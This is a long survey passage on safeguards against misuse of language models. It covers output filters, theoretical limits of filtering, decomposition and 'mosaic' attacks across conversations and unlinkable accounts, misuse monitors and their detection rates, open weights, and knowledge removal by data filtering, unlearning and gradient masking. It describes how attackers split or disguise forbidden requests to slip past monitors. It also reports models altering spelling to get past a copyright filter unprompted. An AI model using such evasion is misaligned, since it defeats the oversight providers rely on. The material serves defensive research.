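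Much of the content still got through. When the filter blocked the exact next token, the models often made a spelling mistake, changed the punctuation or replaced "and" with "&", then continued the memorised passage. Nobody had told them to evade the filter. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar filter, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code, but it let a famous function through after small changes in style.

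Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. By this standard, unfiltered models reproduced up to twice as much memorised text as exact matching had detected. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the team chose 0.75 by looking at examples. The filter made the models' output much less similar to the training text, but it gave less protection than "no exact copies" suggests.

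The mechanism in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* also misses paraphrases. In the Merkel example, a ban on the sentence "Her mother tongue is German" does not block "She grew up speaking German". A trained classifier can catch both, but the limits of filters that judge meaning are harder to determine.

### Answers in an unknown disguise

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that output filters have limits that no training can remove. Their first argument concerns answers that contain computer programs. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Only some programs act as malware, so no filter can correctly decide for every program whether it is malware.

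The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out a filter that recognises most malicious programs and blocks any program it cannot classify, with some false positives. To exploit the limit it proves, an attacker would need a program whose behaviour is hard to work out in advance. Laboratory instructions in plain language are not programs, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

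Their second argument holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the filter reads only the answer, that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, and that a disguised text is as harmful as the original if its reader can undo the disguise. Suppose the filter permits text *a* and forbids text *b*. Some reversible transformation turns *b* into *a*. The user may know this transformation, so *a* may be *b* in disguise, and the filter must forbid *a* too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

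The proof treats an answer as forbidden if it could be a disguised harmful text. A provider does not need to rule out every possible disguise. It can act on the probability of harm, and nearly all ordinary sentences have no hidden meaning. The result also does not cover filters that read the request or the model's activations. Any harmless word could stand for "German" if the user and the model had agreed on it, but that agreement normally has to appear in the conversation, where an exchange classifier can read it. A real attacker therefore needs instructions that pass the other checks and a model that can follow them without mistakes.

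### What a disguise costs the attacker

Attacks that disguise a model's answers can also make them less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. The model could reason before choosing an option. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

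The loss of accuracy grows when an attacker needs several correct answers. If the questions were independent, the model would get five in a row right 22% of the time without a disguise, 2.8% of the time under the milder attack and 0.4% under the other. These figures overstate the protection, because an attacker can ask again and compare the answers.

The two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, which also weakens the argument that disguising output protects against misuse by making the model less accurate. Anthropic calls this variation concerning because attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy even less. Neither attack used a disguise that makes sense only alongside the request, so the accuracy loss from that kind, which exchange classifiers are best placed to catch, is unknown. The loss may also shrink as models improve. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues expected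 models with programming tools to carry out transformations that language models alone got wrong. A provider that relies on this loss would have to measure it again for each new model.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter usually has to be much cheaper than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can make some harmful requests undetectable. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long series of calculations to open. In the standard version, the solver has to find

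r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to square r, keep the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not help.

For example, let n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. Squaring 2 five times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because they know that 33 = 3 × 11. They calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then divide the exponent 2⁵ = 32 by 20, which leaves a remainder of 12. They then only have to compute 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves little work here, but it saves almost all of it when t is in the billions and the primes are hundreds of digits long.

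Ball and colleagues show that if such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, someone could construct a model and a matching source of harmful requests that a much faster filter cannot tell from the innocent ones. The harmful content is locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Two further theorems extend the result to filters at least as strong as the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key.

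An attacker would therefore need a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, which probably means tampering with the model or having its cooperation. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their work is a good reason to distrust any claim that a filter is guaranteed to work, but it does not show how often filters fail on the models companies offer.

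Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters holds even when the filter is no weaker than the model. For every model, they show that there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. However, they construct the measure of harm as well as the second model. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that neither an efficient filter nor a person hoping to learn from the answer could solve.

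The theorem therefore applies better to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee than to harmful instructions. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for a weapon must be understandable to their user, which usually gives a classifier something to detect. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. The theorems do not rule out probes, which have that access, but they do not show that probes succeed either.

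### Harmful wholes made of permitted parts

An attacker may be able to get blocked information without disguising it, by combining harmless answers from separate conversations. Suppose a provider blocks any output that states Angela Merkel's mother tongue. A user asks in one conversation where she grew up, and in another what language people there speak at home. Both answers are true, harmless and in plain language, but together they reveal her mother tongue.

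Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They argue that anyone can divide a text into parts so small that a useful model has to permit them, down to single letters. A filter that checks each conversation separately cannot detect their purpose. Two permitted answers are enough in principle, because a series of yes-or-no answers can convey any text, but a page of 3,000 characters, at eight answers per character, would take 24,000 answers, all of them correct.

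The attacker also has to know which parts to request and how they fit together. Someone who assembles a text letter by letter must already know the text, and so learns nothing. The argument therefore applies least to a novice without a plan and most to a skilled person who lacks a few details. A second language model may narrow this difference by giving the novice a plan.

### Measuring what leaks

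Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested this possibility. A small open-weight model divided a forbidden question into harmless ones, put them to a larger, guarded model, and combined the answers. Instead of judging whether any single answer was harmful, the team measured how much closer the small model came to the correct answer:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ ÷ p₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the small model assigns to the correct answer before and afterwards. The ratio alone would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although only the first attacker ends up likely to be right. Multiplying by p₁ corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first rise gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second 0.02.

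The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The team used biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe, and used the same guard to check all requests and answers. For comparison, the team also used the small models to run PAIR, an automated jailbreak that seeks a direct answer to the forbidden question. An attack typically took six exchanges.

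| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage, divided question | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, divided question | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Dividing the question leaked more information and triggered fewer flags in every row, though the difference in leakage for Mistral in chemistry was not statistically significant. An attacker who starts at 25% ends at about 81% with a leakage of 0.95, and at about 55% with a leakage of 0.43.

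The test is much easier than a real attack, because it only requires picking the right option out of four, not producing a working plan. The questions may not be very dangerous either. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) notes that leading models almost never refuse WMDP questions.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues also calculated what a guarantee against leakage would cost. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most

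kε + D

where D reflects how far the answers depend on one another and can be zero. To limit the total to 0.1 over 100 questions, a provider could allow only 0.001 per answer, even with D at zero. One way to ensure this is to return the model's answer with a certain probability and an empty answer otherwise. If the most revealing answer leaks 0.5, the provider can return a real answer only 0.001 ÷ 0.5 of the time, or once in 500 requests. Harmless users lose the same share of answers wherever the provider applies this method.

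A more general bound applies to every method that guarantees such a limit. It expresses the dual-use problem mathematically, because the users who can lose most under it are those who want nearly the same knowledge as an attacker, such as virologists.

The guarantee has such large drawbacks because it must hold for the most revealing question and the best-placed attacker. To calculate the limit, the provider would also have to know what every possible attacker already knows. An ordinary filter offers much weaker assurance but can still reduce leakage with far smaller drawbacks. The result shows, however, that a provider cannot claim to have contained a piece of knowledge merely because no single answer contains it.

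### Watching many requests together

A provider can respond to a harmful task divided into several requests by examining the requests together. This is easiest when they are all in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which can use tools such as email. The transcripts include 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones for comparison. A language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools.

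The team's monitors judged what the agent was doing instead of only the content of the conversation. On divided tasks, they reached an AUC of 0.95. This is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. (It is a different area from the precision-recall figure that OpenAI reports.)

The monitors separated harmful from harmless transcripts well but were much worse at flagging the harm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task, typically a span of ten messages. In one example, the agent completes the task at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to prevent the damage. On divided tasks,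 all the monitors often missed this window.

Detection is harder when an attacker spreads the requests over many conversations. When Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3 on single requests, its AUC was only 0.60 for parts of divided questions, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

They then built a monitor that scores all of a user's requests (between 10 and 400 in the test), keeps the 30 most suspicious, and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history helped the stronger model much more.

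Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push suspicious requests out of a record of recent ones by sending harmless requests. But padding the record with harmless requests still caused many more false positives. Even an AUC of 0.86 is low when attackers are rare. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, about 1,400 harmless users would on average score higher than the attacker. The real number might be lower, because the harmless requests in the single-request test also concerned hazardous subjects, which most customers never ask about.

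This kind of monitoring requires the provider to store request histories, which is one purpose of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The provider must also know which requests come from the same person.

### Accounts that the provider cannot link

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to detect divided tasks without any information about users. Their system converts each request into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for all earlier requests. Training brings the parts of one harmful task close together, even if their subjects seem unrelated. For a harmful request i, the training penalty is

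Lᵢ = −(1 ÷ |P(i)|) Σₚ log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)]

P(i) contains the other parts of the same task, j runs over all other requests in the training batch, zᵢ·zⱼ measures how close two requests are, and τ is a constant. In a batch with one matching part and three harmless requests, the penalty is log 4, or 1.39, if all four are equally close to request i. If zᵢ·zₚ/τ rises to 2 for the matching part while the harmless requests stay at 0, the penalty falls to 0.34. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful groups without pulling them toward each other.

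In use, the system blocks a request that is close enough to an earlier one in this sense. It also uses a second, unchanged encoder to find near-repeats of earlier requests and applies the same verdict to them. This prevents it from blocking a common harmless question just because many people ask it.

The dataset has 3.62 million requests and more than 8,600 harmful aims. The system blocked at least one request for over 76% of the aims that were not in the training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers before it. In a separate comparison, requiring three earlier matches before a block, instead of one, cut detection from 77% to 51%.

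These are good results for anonymous traffic, but blocking one part of an attack may not end it, since the attacker can try again. In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.2% would also block about 200,000 harmless requests, four times as many as at 0.05%.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which an attacker spreads a task over accounts that the provider cannot connect. If three accounts each request one part, the requests could come from three strangers or from one person who controls all three accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies on them must treat both cases the same way. Reading the answers does not help, because they do not reveal who collects them.

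Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that when an attack is split into parts across several requests, the outcome of a single attempt depends on how harmless users request the same parts. If those users have established accounts, a monitor can block requests from new accounts more readily while blocking few harmless users. If harmless requests also come from new accounts, the monitor cannot distinguish them from the attacker's. If it then blocks a random 1% of requests for each part, a four-part attack would succeed at the first attempt 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the time. When attackers can retry and learn from each block, their success rate approaches 100% for any fixed low rate of false positives.

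The team tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A policy was allowed to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy, including one that knew exactly what each request would provide, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. The harmless requests in the *TwinGate* study came mostly from general collections of instructions, which probably made attacks easier to recognise there.

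The proof assumes an attacker who knows how to divide the task, has a model that can combine the answers, and can open new accounts without leaving a trace that links them. Many people who misuse chatbots will lack at least one of these, and a monitor that follows individual accounts can still catch them. Against an attacker who has all three, Sun, Zhao and colleagues recommend measures outside the text, such as linking accounts more reliably, making new identities harder or more expensive to obtain, or controlling how people use the answers. Checking identities would make it harder for one person to pose as several strangers, but it would also end anonymous access for everyone else.

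## Weights without a filter, and methods that remove the knowledge

Every monitor described so far is a separate program that the provider runs alongside the model, so the model's weights do not include it. Someone who runs the weights elsewhere gets the model's knowledge and refusal training, but no output moderation unless they install it themselves, which an attacker has no reason to do. For weights outside the provider's control, the surest protection is for them not to contain the harmful knowledge.

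### Who decides whether a filter runs

| Situation | Who decides whether a filter runs | The model's own refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads an open-weight model | The person who runs it | Present, but easy to train away |
| Someone steals a hosted model's weights | The thief | Present, but easy to train away |
| An operator leaves the filter out | The operator | Present, unless the operator removes them too |
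| A customer retrains a model through the provider's service | The provider | May weaken |

Open-weight models are the most common case. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 under a licence that lets people use, modify and retrain the model. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, so few people can run it at home. Many will rent it from a hosting company, which can add a classifier but doesn't have to.

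Moonshot can't correct a mistake in a copy of Kimi that someone has already downloaded. It could publish a safer version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep it. By contrast, when Anthropic learned of the bypass of Fable 5, it retrained a classifier on its own servers, and the fix applied to every user at once. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Attackers already use such models. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

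AISI has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If the estimate is right, a filter on a leading closed model keeps a hacking skill from most attackers for about half a year. After that, they can get the skill from open weights that come with no filter.

The gap may be even smaller in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent leading models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run its own code, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. But TechInformed notes that the closed US models were tested with their external safeguards off, while the public can use them only with the safeguards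 on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits. Someone without special access may therefore get more help from a weaker model like K3 than from a stronger one that a classifier interrupts.

A thief who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's output filter, as anyone can with an open model. Stolen weights could be more dangerous than published ones, because a company that relies on filters has less reason to limit what its model knows. A thief who copied Claude Fable 5 would also have Claude Mythos 5, since the two share one set of weights.

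An operator can also leave the filter out deliberately. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI ran OpenAI models without their safeguards against a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in every completed run, typically in 15.4 hours and for $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI cautions that the network had no human defenders and that a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than intended. Evaluators switch the safeguards off to measure what the weights can do, so the result is also a fair indication of what someone who stole the weights would get.

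### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. When a provider offers this as a service, the customer uploads the examples, the provider trains a private copy, and the customer uses the copy through an API without receiving its weights.

Suppose the hardware shop fine-tunes a model on 2,000 of its old customer conversations, none of them harmful. The new copy may still refuse less often than the original, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals. The shop's training does not change the provider's output classifier, which has its own weights, so the classifier can still check the copy's answers.

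Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads, so the provider would have to test the probe again on each fine-tuned copy or rely on classifiers that read text. A malicious customer might also fine-tune a copy to disguise its answers. The instructions for a disguise are normally in the conversation, where an exchange classifier can read them, but after fine-tuning they may exist only in the weights. The provider can screen the uploaded training examples for this, but the examples may be disguised as well.

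### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of the weights is not to train on it. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from a model's training data, then tried to teach the model what they had removed.

Their filter is a cascade, like those that screen chatbot traffic. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The first stage keeps any training document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of the documents. A small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. This second stage should keep advice to cover one's cough to avoid spreading pathogens, but remove a description of how to make a pathogen. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the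 computation needed to train the model.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list of terms caught. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The "weak" filter was just as broad in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, so it removed only 5.0% of the documents there.

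Much of the removed text was probably harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the classifier's precision at 44% for a recall of 98%, so more than half of the documents it rejects would be rejected by mistake. The list of terms alone is even cruder. O'Brien and colleagues accepted these errors because they wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible.

They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly. When the prompt did not list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss on general tests outside biology. A loss would most likely appear in harmless biology, since a filter that removes one document in twelve has presumably also removed some useful biology.

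### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker who has the weights can train the model on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

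Three hundred million tokens is not much text, about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. Producing WMDP and its accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to get. An attacker who had collected that much expert text would also need the model less.

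Giving a filtered model the facts in the prompt is much easier. A model that never learned Merkel's mother tongue can state it after reading her biography. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each of which a layperson could easily answer given the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included that summary. This is a serious gap if a model can search the web, but only for facts available there.

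The team partly closed the gap with circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes a forbidden subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the summary. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. For a hosted model, output moderation covers this case well, because a classifier can flag a dangerous answer whether the facts came from the weights or from a web page.

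### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering training data seems to suit precise knowledge that comes from a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why other researchers got less durable results when they filtered out toxic text, since a model can produce such text without knowing particular facts. Moonshot's work on Kimi suggests that practical skills are hard to filter out too.

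Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for success. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

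To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without the removal. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

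| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points without the removal and by 47.7 points with it, so about five-sixths of the gain remained. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released model still succeeds more than twice as often as its predecessor, despite its developer's attempt to limit this ability.

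One possible reason is that the removal came late. Moonshot started from K3, whose weights already contained whatever it had learned about security, and better general training may have made that knowledge more usable. The other possible reason is that the model rebuilt the skill of writing exploits from its parts, since ordinary debugging also involves reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it will fail, running a test and correcting the guess. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require training a model from the beginning without security material.

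Evidence from ordinary programming makes the second explanation plausible. *Hybrid-Gym* trained coding agents on component tasks, such as tracing dependencies between parts of a program. The agents improved by 25.4 percentage points on a test of repairing real software, although their training included no repairs. If hacking works similarly, a developer can filter out descriptions of known attacks without making the model a worse programmer, but removing its ability to find new attacks would also weaken its programming. Biology may be easier to filter, because a model cannot work out the result of a laboratory experiment by trial and error in code.

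The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot's stated goal, which was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make Kimi harmless. By that standard, 81% is acceptable if other available models can do more, as DeepSeek's open model could on Moonshot's own test. Removing more of the skill would have denied attackers little, and Moonshot argues that defenders need such models to check old software. But the standard has the same weakness as Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks. Each new release raises the level that the next one may reach, so developers could all follow the rule while open models became steadily more dangerous.

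Other Chinese developers have chosen differently. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Alibaba can therefore still add or improve an output filter, but Moonshot can do so only for people who use Kimi through its own service.

### Unlearning after training

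A developer whose model already has the knowledge can try to take it out. One simple method trains the model to get worse at the forbidden texts while staying good at the rest:

loss = −(error on forbidden texts) + α × (error on other texts)

Training reduces the loss by increasing the first error and reducing the second. The constant α sets how much weight the other texts get. A widely used alternative, RMU, disturbs the activations when the model processes the forbidden subject. A third method trains the model on wrong answers.

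A model that fails a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or only stopped producing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell which. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the birth years of 100 politicians. An attacker who knows 80 of them trains the model on those and then asks for the other 20. The 80 birth years don't help anyone guess that of Angela Merkel, one of the 20, so if the model now gets hers right, the information must still have been in the weights. Her native language would not work for this test, because a model could infer it from her career.

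Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ stands for the weights after normal training, and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, even someone who could analyse the weights perfectly would have to guess whether Merkel was born in 1954 or 1955.

They applied the three methods to a model with 8 billion weights, using questions about the dates of historical events, general exam subjects and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. They limited the strength of the unlearning so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the supposedly forgotten questions and tested it on 157 others. To see how much had returned, they calculated

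recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one scored 53% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%. With four options per question, both would get 25% by guessing, so the share of real knowledge recovered would be (53 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25), or 80%. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still in the model, and retraining on some of the questions seems to have restored access to the whole subject.

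Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when researchers test it on facts they have just taught the model. Such tests are convenient because researchers can invent the facts, but they may exaggerate how well a method would remove knowledge the model learned in its main training.

Newer methods are stronger but have not solved the problem. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtering with circuit breaking, which had withstood retraining best in an earlier comparison. With the weights unaltered, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But its protection weakened quickly when the team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Someone who adapted a downloaded model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

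This weakness matters much less for a hosted model, whose users can change the weights only through the provider, if at all. Unlearning can be an inexpensive extra layer of defence there, but it is poor protection for weights that a developer is about to publish.

### Reserving weights for dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is difficult partly because training seems to spread knowledge through the whole network, as suggested by the backup routes Hochman and colleagues found. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which tries to prevent this spread by choosing during training which part of the network stores knowledge of a subject.

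For each training text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Normally the algorithm then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that texts on a chosen subject change only the weights reserved for that subject. After training, the developer can delete those weights.

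Shilov and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They sort the training texts into three groups.

| Training text | How the model makes its prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the dangerous subject | With all weights | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as safe | With the reserved weights set to zero | Only the others |
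| Unlabelled | With all weights | All |

The safe texts train the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting those weights later does little damage. The unlabelled group is useful because a developer can rarely label everything with confidence.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns as much from it as it would in normal training. With gradient masking, the reserved weights already hold most of the model's knowledge of the subject, so a missed document tends to change those weights most, even though its updates aren't restricted to them. Deleting the reserved weights then also removes what the model learned from that document.

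Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as a normally trained model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

leakage = 0.965 million ÷ 144 million ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same texts would by definition have a leakage of 100%. The method's leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that trend continued, the method would work better on large models, but even the largest model tested is tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

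The team then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well (strict filtering). At the same level of general knowledge, gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than strict filtering did. It needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

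To test how thoroughly the biology knowledge had been removed, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge. For comparison, the original training data included about 137 million tokens of biology.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge | Compared with the biology in the original data |
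|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million tokens | about 10% |
| Weak filtering | 85 million tokens | 62% |
| Strict filtering | 92 million tokens | 67% |
| Gradient masking | 92 million tokens | 67% |

RMU leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to make it accessible again. With the other methods, the attacker has to retrain the model on much of the subject. Part of gradient masking's result may reflect the model's slightly lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared the gradient-masked model with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages of retraining.

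This approach has not always worked so well. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar form of gradient masking to confine memorised passages to reserved units. The model performed worse than a normal one even before the researchers deleted those units, and deleting them did more damage the longer the model had trained. That experiment assigned every text to one part of the network or the other. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the non-biology text could change all the weights, which may explain why general ability suffered less.

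The method may also work less well on a large chatbot. Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text because models this small can't help with dangerous tasks. Biology made up almost 4% of the training data, a much larger share than dangerous knowledge would. Shilov and colleagues also expect the models to remain able to use facts supplied in the prompt, as filtered models can. Hacking may be harder to confine than Spanish or biology because much of the skill would lie in the weights for general programming. This overlap with general programming also makes hacking hard to filter.

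Unlike filtering, the method produces both a complete model and a limited one from a single training run, because the developer can make the limited one by deleting the reserved weights. A company could give vetted researchers the complete version and everyone else the limited one, much as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, except that the public version would actually lack the knowledge. A jailbreak could not bring the knowledge out, and the company could publish the limited weights without revealing it. The company would still have to protect the complete version from theft.

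### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in how easily a developer can correct a mistake about what to restrict. Anthropic corrected its overly broad biology classifier without retraining Fable 5. A developer who had filtered the same material out of the training data would have had to train a new model or teach the existing one the missing biology afterwards, which may work less well than including the material from the start. Output moderation therefore makes mistakes easier to correct while the provider controls the weights, but it gives no protection once someone else has them.

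| | Filtering the training data | Unlearning | Confinement in reserved weights | Output moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under 1% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance* | A short extra training run | 5% to 6% more training computation in a small model | About 1% of running costs by Anthropic's estimate, for as long as the model is in service |
| Precision | Low, because it removes whole documents and many are harmless | Moderate, with some loss on other subjects | Better than filtering in small models | Highest, because it judges each answer and can consider the request |
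| Ease of correction | Hard, because the developer has to train again | Moderate, because the developer can start again from a saved copy | Hard if the wrong texts went into the reserved weights | Easy, by moving the threshold or retraining the classifier |
| Access for vetted users | Requires a second model | Requires keeping the original model | Two versions from one training run | Different filters for different accounts |
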